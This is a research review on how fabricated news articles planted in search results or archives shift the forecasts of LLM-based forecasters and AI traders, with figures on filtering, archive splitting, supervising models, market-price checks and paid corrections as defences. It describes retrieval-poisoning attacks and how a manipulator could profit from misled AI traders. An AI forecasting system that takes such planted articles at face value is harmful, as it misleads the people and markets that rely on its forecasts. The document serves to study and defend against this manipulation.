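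### Why articles arguing for "no" improved some scores

False articles arguing for "no" could easily improve the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's tests, because the original probabilities of "yes" were much too high on average. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", but the standard version gave "yes" an average probability of 49% and the cautious version gave it 39%.

Reading genuine news had made this bias worse. Without news, the standard version's average forecast was 33% and its score was 0.159, far better than the 0.250 it got with news. Its forecasts rose with the number of articles it found, probably because an event gets more coverage when people think it might happen, and the model treated the coverage as evidence that it would.

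A short calculation shows how much the bias mattered. If a forecaster gives every question the same probability m, and a share b of the questions resolve "yes", its Brier score is

(m − b)² + b(1 − b)

With m at 0.39 and b at 0.15, this comes to 0.185, of which 0.058 is from the first term, which measures the bias. The cautious version scored 0.184, so despite searching, it did about as well as someone who answered 39% every time.

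The "no" articles lowered the cautious version's forecasts by 7.7 points on average, which reduced this bias but improved the score by only 0.007. Subtracting 7.7 points from each forecast would have reduced the bias without any planted articles and improved the score by about 0.031, to 0.153. The articles presumably lowered some forecasts far too much and others hardly at all, which cancelled most of the benefit.

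Correcting the bias first would also eliminate the gain. If the average forecast were already 15%, lowering each forecast by another 7.7 points would worsen the score by about 0.006. False articles that help a badly calibrated forecaster can therefore harm a well-calibrated one.

Hanson and Oprea argue that manipulators can improve market prices because traders do more research when they expect manipulation. A manipulator can also improve a price by accident, if it is too high and she happens to want it lower, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

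The AI tests could not produce that response, because the forecasters had no warning that some of the articles would be false, and nobody had a reason to respond to them by looking for better evidence. When Zhang and Stadie put a false article among the five passages, it replaced a real one, so the model had less genuine news to read.

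## What could take the place of opposing traders for an AI forecaster

The first column of the table lists four obstacles to manipulating a market price. An AI forecaster working alone has hardly any of these protections, though its designers can try to build replacements.

| In a market | For a lone AI forecaster | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger distortions cost much more | False articles cost almost nothing | Legal penalties, checks on who published an article |
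| Traders earn money by correcting the price | Nobody earns anything | Trading on the forecasts, or paying for corrections |
| Traders discount suspicious orders | The model mostly takes news at face value | A supervising model, filtering, splitting the archive |
| Profit pays for new research | The system runs a limited number of searches | Further searches when something looks wrong |

### What a distortion costs

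Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran experimental markets in which AI agents traded with a type of automated market maker that Hanson designed. Suppose the right price for a $1 contract is 50 cents, and a manipulator pushes it up to p dollars and keeps her contracts. With their settings, her average loss in dollars is

50 × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

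This comes to about $2 for a push to 60 cents, $9 for 70 cents, $22 for 80 cents and $51 for 90 cents. If opposing traders bring the price back down, she has to pay again to restore it.

Larger distortions of an AI forecast also take more effort, but the effort starts close to zero. In Lu and Zhang's tests, one false article per question raised the standard forecaster's probability by an average of 13 percentage points, and ten raised it by 27. A small language model could write all ten articles for next to nothing.

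Legal penalties can make manipulation more expensive. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which a false takeover offer raised Avon's share price by 20% and US regulators froze the profits. But unlike the cost that a market automatically imposes on every manipulator, a legal penalty works only if the authorities find the culprit.

The company running an AI forecaster has a commercial reason to correct for manipulation, but may not notice it, because false articles that favor the correct outcome about half the time can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

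### Noticing that a story looks wrong

The source named on a false article made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecaster, whereas a careful reader would trust a surprising story more if it came from Reuters than from an unknown website. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites and the most common outlets in the archive, the average forecast rose by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 points respectively.

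Instructions to be careful didn't help either. Lu and Zhang told the cautious version to be sceptical of speculative and single-source reports, yet five false articles arguing for "yes" raised its forecasts by 29 points, compared with 22 for the standard version. Its stricter test of relevance had removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the standard version.

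Stronger models can detect some signs of a false story. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the false passages, but also for 46% of the genuine ones. If 50 of every 1,000 articles were false, the models would flag 49 of them at those rates, along with 434 genuine articles, so about nine out of ten flagged articles would be genuine. The models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was false, picking it 94% of the time. They can often tell which story looks oddest, but they can't check from memory whether a recent event happened.

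The AIA Forecaster has a supervising model that could act on such doubts. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor's output pointed out that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the supervisor is allowed to replace the ten agents' average only when its confidence is high, and it did so in 10 of the 300 runs in which every agent had received the article. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction the false article suggested.

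A trader with doubts can make a smaller bet, but the supervisor has to either accept the average or replace it. A more flexible rule might help. For example, if the supervisor assigned a story a 50% chance of being true, it could report the midpoint between the forecasts with and without that story. Zhang and Stadie suggest discounting events that only one source reports, which would need no extra model calls, but they haven't tested this.

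Such a rule would also slow the forecaster's response to real news, which often starts with one source. In Kyle's model, an informed trader can offset this kind of discounting by trading more, but an honest reporter has no similar way to do so.

The supervisor can also run up to three more searches where the agents disagree, which is the closest this system comes to research prompted by suspicion. However, agents that have all read the same false story may not disagree. In all 11 overrides that favoured the article, the supervisor's own searches had found the article again. A trader with money at stake could instead phone the company or check court records.

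### Two manipulators who disagree

If one manipulator buys 1,000 contracts and another sells 1,000, the price should end up roughly where it started. Zhang and Stadie used 41 stock questions to test whether opposing false articles would cancel out in the same way. They put both articles among the five passages the model read and counted how many predictions were too small for a user to act on.

| False articles | Forecasts in the first article's direction | Forecasts too small to act on |
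|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% |
| One | 86% | 30% |
| Two, pointing opposite ways | 44% | 31% |

The second article cut the first one's influence by about half, but it didn't make the models' predictions more cautious. The typical predicted move was still 1.9 times as large as without false news. In one case, a model had predicted a 0.6% rise in Texas Instruments' shares. After reading about an invented supply deal with Apple and an invented antitrust lawsuit, it predicted a 4.0% rise when the deal came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit did. This is an extreme example, since coming first gave an article an advantage of only about 9 percentage points on average.

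A large prediction can be reasonable even when there is news on both sides. If a company wins a big contract and faces a lawsuit in the same week, one may matter much more than the other. But the conflict rarely affects the models' confidence. Of the 614 explanations they wrote after reading both articles, 83% mentioned the conflict and none expressed uncertainty about the direction.

Averaging the forecasts of the AIA Forecaster's agents helped somewhat. The agents sometimes took opposite sides, which reduced the share of forecasts that followed the first article from 79% to 53%. But the system still made more forecasts large enough to act on than it had with no false news.

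### Combining forecasts that share an error

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy when their errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A false article that every agent reads pushes all their forecasts in the same direction. In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, such an article changed 60% of decisions by forecasters that searched once, 39% of decisions by single agents in the AIA Forecaster, and 34% of that system's final decisions. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading more genuine news, not from averaging the ten agents. With Grok 4.20 as the underlying model, the improvement nearly disappeared, and the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of the forecasts that opposed the article, compared with 97% for a single search.

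If N forecasts are equally good and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between agents that used the same small model to answer factual questions, so ten of them were worth only 1.4 independent agents. Even a thousand would be worth no more than about 1.4. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

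Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are older, and the 0.77 is partly a result of measuring error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Two people who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which questions they answer.

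Combining models doesn't reliably help even without manipulation. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of AI forecasters on market questions, the average of four models had a Brier score of 0.219, while the best single model scored 0.217 (lower is better).

### Filtering the news and splitting the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences that act on the news before it affects the final forecast. With filtering, the model first checks each passage separately and discards those it classifies as fabricated. With splitting, the operator divides the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. A single false article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts, which is rarely enough to move the median far.

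Each defence stopped most of the effect of a single false article on the stock questions, but both also changed forecasts when there was no false article. The last column shows how many decisions changed when the researchers reran the undefended forecaster.

| Defence | Reversal rate without it | Reversal rate with it | Decisions it changed on ordinary days | Decisions changed by a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
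| Filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Splitting | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The filter removed almost every false article, but also 34% of the genuine passages. When tested on genuine articles that were new to the forecaster, it discarded 47% of them. Splitting kept the genuine news but cut the forecaster's response to a new article by about a third. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on ordinary days, but short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a moderate loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

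Lu and Zhang's version of splitting did better on ordinary days. They made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. This reduced the reversal rate for a single false article to 18%, not far above the 12% that occurs by chance. It also improved the standard forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because merely finding more articles no longer made the forecaster more confident. The forecaster still scored better without any news.

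They also tried accepting only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. This blocked false articles from unknown websites without reducing accuracy, but it protects a forecaster only if the operator can verify who published each article.

None of these defences stopped more determined manipulators. Zhang and Stadie found that filtering and splitting worked better together, but enough effort could still overcome the combination. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. A system that searches the open web can't use this combined defence, because its operator doesn't control the archive and so can't split it.

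In Choo and colleagues' laboratory markets, managers who suspected manipulation ignored good prices. A filter that flags half of all fresh news as untrustworthy does similar harm to the forecaster it protects.

### AI forecasters that trade

An AI forecaster could face opposing traders if it traded on its forecasts in a prediction market. Lu and Zhang's forecaster was misled into an 85% forecast that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin. Had it been trading, it would have bought contracts priced at 1 cent, and anyone who knew better could have profited by selling to it. In Hanson and Oprea's terms, the misled forecaster would have been a noise trader, whose trades reward other people for finding out the truth.

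Others have already made some profit from AI traders. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six leading models traded on Kalshi for 57 days with $10,000 each, and each lost between 16% and 31%. These models were the agents in *Prediction Arena* (2026) and could search the web for evidence before trading. Nobody has shown that false news caused their losses, and even good forecasts don't guarantee profitable trades. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) cites several cases of models that predicted well but did not make a profit.

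AI traders can also correct manipulated prices if they have good information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders separate clues that together determined whether a contract would pay out. The market opened at 30, 50 or 70 cents, partly to test whether a manipulated price would do lasting harm. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the typical final price was almost exactly right. It implied a 73% probability for the correct answer in a harder kind and only 50% in the hardest, which required traders to work out what the others had inferred about one another. The opening price made no detectable difference on average, but it mattered in the hardest puzzles.

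A manipulator doesn't always lose money by trading, however. She can buy contracts, publish a false story and then sell to the AI traders who believe it. Their owners lose money and she profits, as in a scheme to inflate a share price. Opposing traders can still profit by selling at the inflated price, but they compete with the manipulator for the same money, and her success gives others a reason to copy her.

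Markets with plenty of opposing traders can still react strongly to false news. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). In 2021, the cryptocurrency Litecoin rose about 30% on a false report of a partnership with Walmart, before Walmart denied it.

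Walmart had a reason to correct the false Litecoin story whether or not it traded Litecoin. A denial like that could also help an AI forecaster, if somebody notices the false story and the forecaster searches again after the denial. An obscure article that only an AI forecaster has found may never prompt a denial.

### Traders who are misled together

Noise traders do limited damage when they make different mistakes, because many of their trades cancel out. But AI traders that read the same false story may all trade in the same direction.

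Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI traders bought and sold alongside noise traders. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90, and the AI traders received an estimate of it. When they read harmless market commentary, all their trades pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of the trades pushed the price towards the true value.

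No trader in the simulation had reason to know the commentary was wrong, so this is an AI version of the earlier example in which nobody adjusts to the manipulator. A single well-informed trader with enough money could have made a large profit. The commentary was also unusually forceful, because it appeared in every round and told the traders to act on the lower estimate. The result shows what can happen when every trader relies on the same source, but not how often that occurs in real markets.

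Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues compared seven models in pairs and found that more capable models made more similar trades, after accounting for how they responded to mispricing. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The link with capability is less certain than their statistics suggest, because there were only seven models and each appears in six of the 21 pairs.

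Wang and Saxena found a similar danger in a simulated stock market. Three models each sold their whole holding after one false headline. With 400 agents that behaved this way, the market crashed in every run. Automatic trading halts and loss limits that didn't depend on the model's judgement prevented the crash. These safeguards protect the owners' money and give other people time to respond, but they don't show what the asset is worth.

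Markets can still do better than discussion when many participants are hostile. Begin and colleagues compared trading with debate among ten agents, some of whom they had told to promote wrong answers. With nine hostile agents, the market chose the right answer 60% of the time and the debate 44%. With only one, the debate did better, at 74% against 68%. In another test, the researchers told hostile agents not to trade when the price already strongly favoured the right answer, as a manipulator worried about money might do. The market's accuracy with nine hostile agents then rose to 75%. But the questions tested general knowledge, and the honest agents were very confident, which made their consensus unusually expensive to overturn.

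Thin markets offer less protection. The simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* suggest that a large trader with a mistaken view moves the price in proportion to his share of the market's money. If AI traders hold half the money and one false story misleads them all, they affect the price like a single trader with that share. Rasooly and Rozzi's small manipulations on Manifold were still affecting prices after 60 days, even though nobody was trading to maintain them.

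### Using a market price as a check

An AI forecaster that doesn't trade could still compare its forecasts with market prices, the kind of check Lu and Zhang recommend. In their test, market prices were much more accurate than the best forecaster, even before any manipulation. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold price from the same date, where lower is better. A large gap between an AI forecast and the price in an active market is therefore a good reason to recheck the evidence.

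A forecaster can also check a news story against the market's reaction to it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that any share price response remaining an hour after a real headline about a company was too small to measure. If a report of a multibillion-dollar fine came out yesterday and the company's share price hasn't moved, the report is probably false or unimportant.

The simplest way to use a market price is to average it with the forecast, but a false story can still affect the result. When *AIA Forecaster* combined its forecasts with prices from liquid markets, the best mix gave the forecasts about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either source alone. In the Bitcoin example, that mix would have risen from about 6% to 29% after the false reports, when the market price was 1%. But in *ForecastGym*, even a mix that gave the models only a fifth of the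 weight was slightly worse than the market price alone (0.179 against 0.176).

When an AI forecast differs greatly from the market price, it may be better to investigate the gap than to average the two. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that AI forecasters did best relative to markets when prices were near 50%, and worst when the market was confident. An AI forecast that contradicts a very confident market therefore deserves particular suspicion. This check is weaker when the market is unsure, because a false story can then move the forecast from one side of 50% to the other without creating a large gap.

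All of this depends on the market having its own sources of evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models stayed close to the market price when they could see it. That could protect them from a false article, but it would also lead them to copy a manipulated price. If traders also rely on AI forecasts, the price and the forecast can reinforce each other when both are wrong.

Many questions have no market. A company might ask an AI forecaster whether a supplier will deliver on time, but nobody outside the company would know or care enough to bet on it. A forecast from Zhang and Stadie's copy of the AIA Forecaster cost about 26 cents, so people can use such systems for thousands of questions that would never attract traders.

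### Paying for corrections

Where no market exists, the operator of an AI forecaster could pay people to correct it. *Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) analysed a similar idea for online ratings, which sellers and their rivals often try to distort. In its model, people trade a contract that pays according to the quality of a piece of online content, measured by the advertising revenue it later earns. The contract's price serves as the rating. Users can pay c to learn about the quality, and a manipulator gains or loses outside the market as the rating changes.

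Yan and Van Roy measured how much larger the rating's typical error is than the error of someone who has paid for the information. The ratio is

e^(ac)

where a measures how much users dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, for example, the rating's error is about 11% larger. The manipulator's aims don't appear in the formula. When users are less sure what he wants, research becomes more profitable, and more of them pay for it until the error is back where it was. Manipulation therefore leaves accuracy unchanged in this model, whereas in Hanson and Oprea's it can improve accuracy.

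The manipulator also loses money to the other users on average if the price is already fairly informative (its correlation with what users can learn about quality is above 0.71). He can't avoid this by trading through several accounts. These results are purely theoretical and assume that users can borrow without limit and know how much the manipulator's aims tend to vary.

For an AI forecaster, the operator could reward anyone who improves the Brier score. Suppose a corrector changes a forecast from q to r, and receives

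$100 × [(q − y)² − (r − y)²]

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative result means that the corrector pays the operator. If a false article has raised the forecast to 85% and the true probability is 5%, changing it to 5% earns $64 on average. Suppose it costs $20 to check the story, and a true story would leave nothing to correct. Checking is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is at least a 31% chance that the story is false. Correcting a 5-point error would earn only 25 cents on average, so small distortions would probably remain.

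This would reward people for corrections and give them a reason to look for new evidence. It works only for questions with a clear outcome, and correctors may have to wait a long time for their money. The operator also has to fund the rewards, because the person who planted the article has lost nothing. But in Yan and Van Roy's model, the manipulator has to buy or sell the contract to distort the rating, so his losses help pay the people who correct it.

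A manipulator could even exploit the scheme by planting a false article, waiting for the forecast to move and then claiming the reward for correcting it. She would not need to do any research, since she already knows the story is false. Extra accounts are useless to the manipulator in Yan and Van Roy's model, but here a second account would let her hide that she wrote the story she is correcting.
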